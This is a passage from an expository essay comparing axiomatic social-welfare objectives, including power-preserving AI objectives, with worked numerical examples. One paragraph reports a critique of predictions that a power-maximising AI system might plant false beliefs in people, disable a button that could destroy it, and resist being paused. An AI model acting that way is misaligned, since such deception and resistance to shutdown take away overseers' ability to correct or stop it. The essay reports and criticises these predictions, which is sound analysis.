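In 1993 the economist Paul Milgrom gave another reason to exclude concern for others from a social objective, arguing that including it counts some people's consumption twice. Mori also cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin in connection with this objection. Suppose a meal gives a boy 1 unit of utility, and his mother gains 0.5 because she cares about him. A society that adds up full utilities counts his meal as 1.5, but counts the same meal for an orphan, who enjoys it just as much, as only 1. If it has one meal to give away, it will give it to the boy instead of the orphan because his mother cares about him.

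A defender of including concern for others can reply that nothing has been counted twice, because the boy's enjoyment of the meal and his mother's added happiness are separate benefits to separate people. Ignoring her benefit would leave out part of how well her life is going. The economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness also favour including such concern. In a review quoted in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), they write that if people are altruistic or averse to inequality, it makes little sense to choose policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption.

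This reply works when concern for others affects the life of the person who has it, as it does for the mother. It is less convincing for a voter who supports foreign aid because she thinks it is just. Her own life may go no better if the policy passes, so counting her support as a benefit to her confuses a moral judgement with welfare. And as *What is the general Welfare?* points out, some people's other-regarding preferences may favour increasing certain inequalities. Including other-regarding preferences would therefore sometimes work against the values that make altruism seem worth counting.

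Double counting changes the ranking only if some people receive more concern than others. If every child had a parent who gained 0.5 from the child's meal, every child's meal would count as 1.5, and the comparison between children would stay the same. Eden obtains a related result in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*. If a society adds up the discounted utilities of past, present and future generations, and population growth is constant, people's concern for their descendants does not affect the social ranking.

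Mori's first theorem avoids double counting if society sets the weights without regard to people's concern for each other. The geometric mean derives the weights from that concern, so it again treats the boy and the orphan unequally. For example, in a group of three, if Bob and Carol each put eight times as much weight on Ann as before, society's weight on Ann quadruples relative to its weights on Bob and Carol.

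## An objective for AI built on other people's power

All the objectives so far require some knowledge of what people prefer or how well off they are. An AI system may lack both, because people's goals change and their choices don't always reveal them. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) therefore propose an objective that has no welfare term and instead promotes people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whether or not anybody currently has them.

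The system needs a model of the world, which gives the probability of each next state after any combination of actions. It also needs a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which Ann has a garden. Heitzig and Potham start with a person's chance of attaining one goal and combine these chances across goals, then people, then time.

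### The chance of attaining a goal

Let C be Ann's capability for a particular goal. It may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, given how she would act if she had that goal. It is 0 if she has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 if the goal already holds, and strictly between the two otherwise. Until she reaches the goal, C depends only on the probabilities of the capabilities she might have at the next step. That dependence must be continuous and increasing, and it must satisfy a version of the independence axiom. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem then gives

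C now = F(expected value of f(C at the next step)),

for some continuous, increasing functions f and F.

The axioms do not determine f and F. Heitzig and Potham considered adding more axioms, but decided that it was "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" and took the simplest functions available. They leave C unchanged inside the expectation and multiply the result by a discount factor γₕ between 0 and 1. C is then the probability that Ann attains the goal, discounted for delay. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below ignore discounting. They also leave out any goal that already holds.

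### One person's power

The next axioms govern how Ann's capabilities combine into a single number, I. Under neutrality, all goals count alike, so I depends only on how many goals she has at each level of capability. I must increase continuously with each capability, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states must not affect which state gives her more power. Adding an unreachable goal must not change I. Together, these axioms imply that I depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

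Two further axioms determine the terms. Reliability preference requires Ann's power to increase if some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Delay invariance requires that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor leave the ranking unchanged. Each term must then be a power of C with an exponent ζ greater than 1. Finally, if Ann faces two unconnected situations at once and her goals are pairs with one goal from each, composition additivity requires her total power to be the sum of her power in each. This leads to a logarithm:

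I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …).

Power is measured in bits. If Ann can attain any of four goals for certain, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she can attain each with probability one half and ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as with one guaranteed goal. Two guaranteed goals would give her 1 bit.

These numbers depend on the pragmatic choice in the first stage. The axioms for C would also allow f(C) = C², with F taking the square root before discounting. A goal with probability one half would then have a capability of about 0.71, and the four uncertain goals would give Ann 1 bit instead of 0.

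The axioms do not determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. If Ann decides which of four outcomes occurs, she has 2 bits of power. If one occurs at random whatever she does, each has probability 1/4, and she has −2 bits when ζ = 2. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power. However, they also require every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which prevents power from being negative, so the symmetry argument works only without that requirement.

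Discounting causes a problem for composition additivity. The proof assumes that Ann's capability for a pair of goals is the product of her capabilities for each. Suppose γₕ = 0.9 and she is certain to attain each goal after one step. Her capability for each is 0.9, but she attains both at the same moment, so her capability for the pair is also 0.9 rather than the product, 0.81. The derivation of the logarithm therefore works for undiscounted final outcomes but not in general.

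### Power across people

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham again assume anonymity, continuity, separability and delay invariance. The score must rise with each person's power, and for a single person it must satisfy composition additivity. They add two axioms about inequality. The Pigou–Dalton principle now applies to power, so moving bits from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement. Disempowerment focus requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged. The result is

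P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ)),

where ξ is any positive number.

With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits of power each give a score of −log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = 1. If one has 1 bit and the other has 3, the score is −log₂(1/2 + 1/8), or about 0.68, although the total number of bits is the same. If we read the earlier options A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (2, 9) and D (0, 10) as bits of power, B ranks first with a score of 3, followed by C with 1.99. But if ξ is below about 0.41, C ranks first.

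The parameter ξ also determines how many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit and Ann loses hers. With ξ = 1, no gain for one other person can make up for her loss, but gains for two others can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. With ξ = 33, no gains for the other eight billion people would be enough. Heitzig and Potham accept that this degree of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

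Disempowerment focus requires that adding an all-powerful person leave the score unchanged. This is possible only if each person's contribution levels off as their power grows, so this axiom alone rules out ranking states by total bits. Adding anyone who is not all-powerful lowers the score. If a person with 2 bits joins two others with 2 bits each, P falls from 1 to 0.42. A system that could influence the birth rate would therefore have a reason to prevent births, even if the new people would be as powerful as everyone else. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

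### Power over time and under uncertainty

The same method gives a score for a whole sequence of moments:

T = −log₂(2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ²2^(−ηP₂) + …),

where P₀ is the score now, P₁ is the score at the next step, and γᵣ is the system's own discount factor. When several futures are possible, the system evaluates them by

L = −log₂(expected value of 2^(−ρT)).

With ρ = 1, a coin toss between futures that score 1 and 3 is worth about 1.68, so the system prefers a future that is certain to score 2.

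At both stages, the theorems allow a linear form, one that favours variation and one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the third because they want the system to keep power steady and reduce uncertainty. They did not need to choose for time, because they also assume that adding a final moment at which everyone is all-powerful changes nothing, and only the third form satisfies that axiom. They have no such axiom for uncertainty, so in that case they do have to choose.

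| Stage | Form the axioms allow | Choice | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaining one goal | F(expected f(C)) | Simplest f and F | γₕ between 0 and 1 |
| One person's power | log₂ of a sum of C^ζ | ζ = 2 suggested | ζ > 1 |
| Power across people | −log₂ of a sum of 2^(−ξI) | – | ξ > 0 |
| Power over time | Three forms listed | Favour steady power | η > 0, γᵣ between 0 and 1 |
| Uncertain futures | Three forms listed | Favour certainty | ρ > 0 |

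The order of the stages is also a choice. Suppose Ann has 1 bit of power today and Bob has 3, and tomorrow they either swap or stay as they are. Each day's score is the same in both cases, so taking turns and a permanent hierarchy rank equally. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first adds up each person's power over time and then combines people. With ξ = 2, η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, taking turns then scores 0.36 and the permanent hierarchy scores −0.09. They prefer the original order mainly for practical reasons, such as having a measure of humanity's power at each moment.

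The formula for T can also reward a system for ending a sequence early. With η = 1 and no discounting, a single moment with P = 1 scores 1, but two such moments score 0. The formula is therefore suitable only for comparing sequences of equal length. Heitzig and Potham avoid the problem in one example by letting the final state repeat forever.

The system uses L to choose actions, and chooses higher-scoring actions more often, to a degree set by a parameter βᵣ. It does not always choose the highest-scoring action, because that would be risky if the formula missed some important aspect of power.

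Heitzig and Potham accurately call their approach "partially axiomatic". The axioms determine much of the shape of the formulas, but the authors choose the rest, and seven parameters remain free. Someone also has to supply the list of possible goals and the model of human behaviour. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), relied on such choices more openly and called the use of a logarithm for individual power "somewhat arbitrary". Composition additivity, the axiom that now supports the logarithm, is the one that conflicts with discounting.

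### Is power a fair stand-in for welfare?

Giving someone more power can leave them worse off because the objective counts goals that nobody has. Suppose Ann wants only to live near her sister. In one city she is certain to live near her sister but can attain no other goal, so her power is 0 bits. In another she could never live near her sister but could attain any of three goals that don't interest her, so her power is 1.58 bits. A system that promotes her power would choose the second city.

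Heitzig and Potham would answer that the system doesn't know what Ann wants, and that she may want something else later. They hypothesize that a system can be both safe and useful without knowing people's goals. They also suggest a compromise in which the system learns about those goals and gives the more likely ones more weight in the sum. This would help Ann, but the system would again have to infer what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

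The list of goals can distort the result too. If a café serves tea and seven kinds of coffee, a list of only "tea" and "coffee" gives a customer 1 bit, while a list of all eight drinks gives her 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every state in the world model as a possible goal. The count would then depend on the world model's level of detail, which they also mention as a possible source of error.

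Even so, counting attainable goals improves on an older measure, "empowerment", which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to future states. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a person with four possible goals. One assistant gives her seven switches unrelated to any of these goals, and another lets her attain whichever goal she has. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment and the useful assistant gives her 3.7. Heitzig and Potham's measure ranks the useful assistant higher, since the switches don't help her attain any of her goals. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

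### Dependence on a model of human behaviour

Ann's power depends on what she would do for each goal she might have, so the system has to predict how often she would make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham count this as an advantage. In one example, a person gives the system an order but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With γₕ = 0.99, the system asks for confirmation once before acting, which raises the person's capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96. A system that maximised Klyubin's measure would have no reason to ask.

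The number of options on a menu is another example. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and the person is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other given option. The system then offers about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, which is 19 if β = 3 and ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham point out that this stops the system from overwhelming people with choices. But with 19 options she gets what she wants only 53% of the time, compared with 83% if there were 5. The system chooses the longer menu because it gives her 2.4 bits instead of 1.8, though she might reasonably prefer the shorter one.

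Small errors in the model can also have large effects. If the system uses β = 4 when the true value is 3, it offers about 54 options, and she gets what she wants only 27% of the time.

The model is designed partly to influence how the system behaves. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham have the system assume that people expect it to take the worst action its commitments allow. They say they chose this assumption because it encourages the system to make commitments. But if the assumption is false, the system will misjudge how much power people have. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

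Heitzig and Potham predict some behaviour that is worrying even if their model is accurate. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that made them better at attaining their goals. In most cases it would disable a button that could destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It would usually allow people to pause it, but not if it expected them to do so too often or if they depended on it too much. Heitzig and Potham reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power, so it is unclear whether the effects are undesirable. That reply assumes the objective measures the right thing, which is the point in dispute.

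### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that empowers one person may take power away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated five-by-five grid containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The researchers measured how strongly each person's actions influenced the state of the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the assistant left them with less influence than an assistant acting at random would have.

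The researchers generated 400 layouts and varied what the assistant could do. Across these abilities, assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. Assistants trained to infer the user's goals and help with them disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96%, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. The 96% rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would never help the user.

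Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The researchers gave both people equal weight but noted that there is "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise.

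Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids the original mistake by counting everyone. It also differs from a simple sum of everyone's power. Suppose an action would raise the user from 2 bits to 5 and lower the bystander from 2 bits to 1. Total power would rise from 4 bits to 6, but with ξ = 1 the score P would fall from 1 to 0.91, so not acting would score higher. This protection depends on how well the system knows who is affected and what they can do. Yang and colleagues consider this a serious difficulty when there are many bystanders. Heitzig and Potham also leave how people affect one another's power to future work.

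### Weighting wellbeing by connectedness

A different proposal keeps welfare but gives up anonymity. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an AI system, or a person, should maximise

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is a being's wellbeing and cᵢ is its connectedness to the agent. An egoist has a connectedness of 1 to herself and 0 to everyone else, while a utilitarian has the same connectedness to all. Hendrycks wants something in between, based on how much of the agent's "identity pattern" (its memories, values and relationships) each being carries. The hope is that an AI system with a long shared history with particular people would treat their wellbeing as part of its own interest.

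In the simplest version, we divide the pattern into independent pieces of information and split the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose an agent's pattern has ten equally informative pieces, and her husband carries four of them. Her connectedness to herself is (6 + 4/2)/10 = 0.8, and to her husband it is 0.2. If somebody makes an exact copy of her, three beings share those four pieces, and her connectedness to her husband falls to 0.13.

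Hendrycks proposes these weights rather than deriving them. Hendrycks lists desirable properties, such as giving less credit for widely shared information, and calls them "guiding heuristics". The formula satisfies these properties, but Hendrycks does not prove that it is the only formula that does, and allows that there may be better ones. The numerical estimates rest partly on informed guesses about how much time people spend together and how quickly memories fade. In these estimates, a person's weight on herself is 0.577, on her spouse 0.093, and on a foreign stranger about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

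The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects to how the formula divides credit. If Bob is being tortured and somebody creates a million copies of him who suffer the same way, the copies share the weight that Bob had alone. The total hardly changes, so under the formula, creating them is almost harmless. Hendrycks says the penalty for shared information is not essential to Eigenism, so a defender could replace this formula with another. But without a theorem that selects the weights, the general equation is compatible with egoism, utilitarianism and almost anything in between.

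## What the uniqueness results assume in common

The theorems so far narrow the choice of objective through their assumptions, and most of them share the same few. To see what each assumption contributes, we can build a single ranking of welfare levels and add the axioms one at a time.

### One ranking, one axiom at a time

In the options A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (2, 9) and D (0, 10), the numbers are the welfare levels of two people. A third person has welfare 5 in all four options. We assume that the ranking is complete and transitive.

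| Axiom added | Form of the ranking | Domain | What can come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity and strong Pareto | Some continuous, increasing function of everyone's welfare | No gaps between levels | Any option |
| Separability | g₁(u₁) + g₂(u₂) + g₃(u₃) | Also three or more people and every combination of levels | Any option |
| Anonymity | g(u₁) + g(u₂) + g(u₃) | As above | B, C, or A and D together |
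| Pigou–Dalton | The same, with g concave | As above | B or C |
| The unit of welfare makes no difference | g is a power or a logarithm | Welfare above zero | B or C |
| Instead, the zero point makes no difference | g is exponential or a straight line | Any welfare level | B or C |
| Neither makes a difference | u₁ + u₂ + u₃ | Any welfare level | C |

Separability allows the ranking to be represented by a sum with one term per person, by a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 and W. M. Gorman later strengthened. The terms can differ between people, so the agent may give herself more or less weight than others. Anonymity makes all the terms the same function g.

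The Pigou–Dalton principle then makes g concave, so a unit of welfare never counts for more when it goes to someone better off. A and D can no longer come first. Transferring 1 from the agent to the other person in A gives (9, 1), which is at least as good as A. Strong Pareto ranks (9, 2) above (9, 1), and anonymity ranks (9, 2) equal to C, so C beats A. Whether C also beats B depends on how concave g is.

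Next, suppose that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number must not change the ranking. The value of a small gain for one person relative to a small gain for another can then depend only on the ratio of their welfare levels. The concave functions with this property are, up to scale,

g(u) = u^(1−α)/(1−α), with α ≥ 0,

where the logarithm takes the place of the formula at α = 1. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. The ranking is the plain sum at α = 0 and approaches maximin as α grows. B overtakes C at about α = 1.21. For α of 1 or more, welfare has to be above zero, because zero has no logarithm or negative power.

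If welfare can be negative as well as positive, much less of this family remains. The general formula that d’Aspremont reports for this case implies that a concave g must consist of two straight lines that meet at zero. For example, a unit of welfare might count double for everyone below zero, but when everyone is above zero, the ranking follows the plain sum.

If instead adding the same number to everyone's welfare must not change the ranking, the relative value of two people's gains can depend only on the difference between their welfare levels. So g is either a straight line or −e^(−ku) for some positive k. B overtakes C at about k = 0.28.

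If neither the unit nor the zero point may matter, only the plain sum is left. Let w be the value of a small gain for someone at level 2 relative to the same gain for someone at level 1. Because the unit doesn't matter, the value at level 4 relative to level 2 must also be w. Because the zero point doesn't matter, each one-unit step from 2 to 4 multiplies the value by w, so the value at level 4 relative to level 2 is also w². Therefore w = w², and since w is positive, it must be 1.

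Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* proves this without assuming that g has a slope at every point. The measurement axiom rules out any special role for a particular level, such as the point Amartya Sen suggested, below which "misery dominates". Maskin notes that the axiom may not look restrictive, since it allows comparisons of both levels and gains.

### Why three people and no gaps

*The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) states the exact theorem behind the second step. It assumes that each person's welfare varies over a connected set (one without gaps), that the outcomes include every combination of welfare levels, and that the ranking responds to at least three people. Under these assumptions, a complete and transitive ranking is continuous and separable if and only if a sum of continuous functions, one per person, represents it.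 This sum is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

With two people, strong Pareto already implies separability, so assuming separability adds nothing. For two people, a ranking based on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, orders outcomes by three times the lower level plus the higher one. The outcomes (0, 5) and (2, 1) both score 5, and the outcomes (2, 8) and (3, 5) both score 14.

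Now suppose that a separable and anonymous ranking of three people's welfare makes these same two judgements. By the first, (0, 5, 8) ties with (2, 1, 8). By the second, applied to the first and last people, (2, 1, 8) ties with (3, 1, 5). So (0, 5, 8) ties with (3, 1, 5). Each contains a person at level 5, whom we can ignore, so (0, 8) must tie with (3, 1), but the Gini ranking gives them scores of 8 and 6. A third person therefore lets us chain comparisons, and the chains force the ranking to be additive. For two people, Wakker has to assume the result of this chain as an extra axiom, the Thomsen condition.

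Gaps between welfare levels cause a different problem. Suppose a doctor has five patients and each either receives treatment or doesn't. The doctor considers it better to treat

- patient 1 than patients 2 and 3,
- patients 3 and 4 than patients 1 and 2,
- patients 2 and 5 than patients 1 and 3,
- patients 1, 2 and 3 than patients 4 and 5.

These judgements can belong to a complete, transitive and separable ranking that satisfies strong Pareto. But no sum can represent that ranking. Each patient appears equally often on the better and the worse side of the four comparisons, so if we gave each patient a value and added up the comparisons, both sides would have the same total.

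Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered this kind of failure in 1959, and they needed an infinite set of axioms to exclude it, according to Conder and Slinko's *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Wakker concludes that there is no straightforward way to test such a set.

The requirement that every combination of levels be possible is also strong, since one person's welfare may limit another's. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, derive additive rankings on smaller sets of outcomes, but these sets must still have no gaps, even when one of the quantities is held fixed.

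### Removing one assumption at a time

The Gini ranking violates separability but satisfies all the other axioms, including both measurement axioms. For three people, it adds 5 times the lowest welfare level, 3 times the middle one and the highest. If the third person has welfare 8, C beats B by 43 to 40. If that person has welfare 1, B beats C by 21 to 20. Someone who thinks that a person's place in the whole distribution matters will welcome this dependence on the third person.

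Leximin satisfies all of the axioms except continuity. No finite set of choices could contradict continuity alone, but Wakker shows that observations can contradict a list of axioms even when they are consistent with each axiom separately. Continuity can therefore exclude observable choices when combined with other axioms.

Without a rich set of outcomes, leximin also becomes possible again, even if we keep continuity. When welfare comes only in whole numbers, every ranking is continuous, because different levels are always at least one unit apart. For three people, ranking outcomes by the sum of g(u) = −1/3ᵘ gives exactly the leximin ranking, so leximin is then a member of the additive family.

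Removing anonymity alone changes nothing, because Pigou–Dalton also requires equal weights. It requires (1, 9) to be at least as good as D, but own welfare + 3 × other's welfare scores (1, 9) at 28 and D at 30. If both axioms are removed, the two measurement axioms still require a weighted sum, but they allow this one, which ranks D first. The sums they allow include the limited and generous altruism in the earlier table of weights, and none of the remaining axioms favours one weight over another.

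Without completeness, the ranking may leave some pairs of options undecided. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, combine continuity, strong Pareto, Pigou–Dalton and separability, and obtain a set of additive functions with concave terms rather than a single function. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. If the set contains the power functions with α from 0 to 1, C is better than B. If α runs from 0 to 2, some functions rank B higher and others rank C higher, so the pair is left undecided. Miyagishima and Yoshida interpret the set as a society's disagreement about how much inequality matters, for instance in climate policy or a pandemic.

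By contrast, allowing fewer comparisons of welfare between people leaves fewer possible rankings, because a ranking can use less information. If we can compare neither levels nor gains, strong Pareto leaves only rankings that give people priority in a fixed order. But if welfare has a meaningful zero and everyone is above it, we can also rank outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare levels, which is the case α = 1. Measuring one person's welfare in units ten times as large divides every product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. D'Aspremont points out that the weighted version of this product matches a solution to the bargaining problem in game theory.

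Finally, all these axioms compare outcomes with the same people in them, so even when they single out the plain sum, they don't determine how to rank populations of different sizes. Blackorby and colleagues extend the additive family to such cases by introducing a critical level c, above which an additional life makes the outcome better. In the simplest case, the ranking adds up each person's welfare minus c. Suppose two people have welfare 4 and we could add a third with welfare 1. With c = 0 the addition makes the outcome better (9 against 8), but with c = 2 it makes it worse (3 against 4). Average utilitarianism also counts the addition as worse, although it agrees with total utilitarianism whenever the population is fixed.

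### The earlier theorems compared

The table below lists the assumptions each main result needs. "Chance" in the separability column means the independence axiom, which is separability applied to lotteries.

| Result | Pareto | Anonymity | Continuity | Separability | Comparisons between people | What is unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility | – | – | Yes | Chance | – | Scale |
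| Harsanyi's weighted sum | Yes | No | Yes | Chance | Left to the weights | Family |
| Relative utilitarianism (Peitler and Schlag) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chance | Through the 0-to-1 scale | Objective, for a given set of options |
| Fixed order of people | Yes | No | No | No | None | Family |
| Leximin, from Hammond equity | Yes | Yes | No | No | Levels | Objective |
| Plain sum (Maskin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | People | Levels and gains | Objective |
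| Self-referent preferences (Neilson) | No | No | Yes | Distance from the agent | Payoffs only | Family |
| Altruism towards descendants (Galperti and Strulovici) | For descendants | No | Yes | Generations | By the first generation's preferences | Family |
| Sum of self-regarding utilities (Mori) | Sovereignty instead | No | Yes | Chance, own and others' outcomes | Left to the weights | Family |
| Geometric-mean weights (Mori) | Unanimity instead | Yes | Yes | As above, plus outside concerns | From people's own trade-offs | Objective |
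| Human power (Heitzig and Potham) | For power | Yes | Yes | People | Power only | Family |

All four results that arrive at a single objective assume some form of anonymity. The derivation of the sum from incremental equity does so indirectly, because incremental equity implies anonymity. Anonymity is much easier to defend for a government than for a parent, and an agent who rejects it for her own choices therefore has a reason not to use any of these results to guide those choices.

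Some form of separability appears in every row of the table except those for leximin and the fixed order of people, and both of these rankings are also separable. Mongin and Pivato show how closely Harsanyi's theorem depends on separability. They arrange welfare in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each way chance might turn out. Society must respect each person's ranking of their own row, and must prefer one grid to another if it is better in one column and the same in the rest. If the ranking of columns is also the same whichever way chance turns out, society has to maximise an expected weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato therefore derive expected utility, which Harsanyi assumed, from the two kinds of separability together with continuity and conditions on the domain.

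This makes the theorem stronger, but utilitarians who want to keep the weighted sum on these terms also have to accept expected utility.

### Measuring the parameter

The axioms that lead to the power family do not determine α, but we can ask people what they think it should be. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) reports a survey that did so, which the polling company YouGov carried out with 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and saw how the population's answers were distributed. They then judged how valuable it would be to raise somebody's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. The survey fixed the value of moving from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents chose a number between 0 and 100 for each higher step.

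| Step | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→7 | 7→8 | 8→9 | 9→10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

In the power family, the value of a small gain at level u is proportional to u^(−α). Layard and Oparina fitted this formula to the seven steps that respondents chose freely and obtained a median estimate of α = 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. The outer steps alone imply the same α, since life satisfaction triples between levels 3 and 9 while the median value falls to 49/83, or 0.59, of its value at level 3, and 3^(−0.48) is also 0.59.

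An α of 0.48 is close to summing the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction. It would rank C above B, but it can still reverse a policy decision. Layard and Oparina compare a policy that moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3 with an equally expensive one that moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second produces more total life satisfaction, but the first is better under the median weights (100,000 against 75,000).

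α is less certain than its small standard error suggests. The estimate rises to 0.62 if we use means instead of medians, and falls to 0.39 if we include the fixed first step. About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their estimated α was −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Layard and Oparina infer that 0.48 may be too low. But the scale stopped at 100, so respondents couldn't say that any later step mattered more than the first.

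How people are asked makes an even larger difference. Layard and Oparina compare their result with a 2026 study by Crispin Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth about 2 to 12 in that study, depending on how one combines the answers, and more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey.

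The estimate also depends on the family we choose before looking at the answers. The power family treats zero on the questionnaire as a real zero. If the same scale ran from 1 to 11, the medians for the outer steps would imply an α of 0.58. An exponential g doesn't depend on where the scale starts, and with k = 0.09 it passes through the same two medians. It also comes closer to most of the medians in between. At level 6, for example, the median answer was 69, while the exponential function predicts 64 and the power function predicts 60. The parameter means little without its formula. *Eliciting health inequality aversion*, an older study of the English public's attitudes to unequal health, reports a parameter of 10.95 for the power family and 0.15 for the exponential one.

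Even a perfect survey would measure only what people believe. Layard and Oparina accept that science cannot answer the ethical question of how much priority to give the less satisfied. They recommend such weights so that public spending reflects the population's values, and they link their use of the median to the idea that the median voter should decide. These are further assumptions about whose opinion should count, and none of the axioms in the first table supports them.

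### Aversion that varies with circumstances

Fixing α means assuming that people should care about inequality to the same degree in good times and bad. But hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, and in a disaster they may instead give scarce equipment to those most likely to survive. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) look for a ranking that changes in this way.

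A simple threshold does not work. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of survival and another 40%, and a single ventilator would double either patient's chance. Giving it to the stronger patient results in survival chances of (0.2, 0.8), with an average of 0.5. Giving it to the weaker one results in (0.4, 0.4), with an average of 0.4. Now suppose the hospital measures overall welfare by this average, maximises it in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.45, and otherwise helps the worst-off. If it treats the situation as a crisis, it helps the stronger patient, and welfare is 0.5, which is above the threshold. If it treats the situation as normal, it helps the weaker patient, and welfare is 0.4, which is below the threshold.

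Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the level of welfare that sets the weights to equal the level that results from them. In one version, the score v of an outcome solves

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest level.

The worst-off person therefore gets more weight as welfare rises. The equal outcome scores 0.40 and the unequal one 0.38, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If we halve all the chances of survival, the scores become 0.20 and 0.22, and the stronger patient gets it. Every objective in the power family would rank the two outcomes the same way in both cases, because halving every chance only changes the unit.

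The axiom that replaces insensitivity to the unit applies in only one direction. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must still be better when everyone's welfare shrinks by the same factor. Echenique and colleagues also characterise the reverse case, in which a society gives the worst-off more priority as conditions get worse, and apply it to spending on education. Each axiom is consistent but leaves open how quickly the weights should change. Choosing between them requires a view about whether worse conditions justify giving the worst-off more priority.

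*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) applies an exponential formula to groups of people who share circumstances such as their parents' income. Its axioms deliberately leave one parameter free, the planner's aversion to unequal opportunities. In the paper's US data, income mobility fell between people born in the 1950s and those born in the 1960s, but social welfare need not have fallen correspondingly if this aversion is low. Few of the paper's comparisons between generations or regions hold across the whole plausible range of the parameter.

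### When the axioms leave no ranking

Mongin and Pivato remark that an additive formula can be read as a characterisation or as an impossibility theorem, depending on whether one finds the formula acceptable. If we keep adding axioms, we may find that no formula satisfies them all. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several results of this kind about populations of different sizes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a simple one with four conditions:

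- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large. Suppose this is true of a thousand people at 100, and that 3 counts as very low.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make things worse. So a thousand people at 101, together with any number of others at 1, are at least as good as the original thousand.
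- **Inequality aversion.** If the group at 1 is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone in the combined population to have 2.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** It is better still if everyone in that population has 3.

The last three conditions imply that a huge population at 3 is better than a thousand people at 100, which contradicts the first condition, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four. Total utilitarianism violates the quality condition. Average utilitarianism violates dominance addition, because adding enough people at 1 would lower the average. Critical-level utilitarianism also violates dominance addition if the critical level is above 1.

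Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives, such as those that help allocate medical care, should not have an objective function in the strict sense. Learning the objective from human feedback would not solve the problem if the result were still a complete ranking. Eckersley instead suggests leaving some comparisons undecided or assigning probabilities to different rankings.

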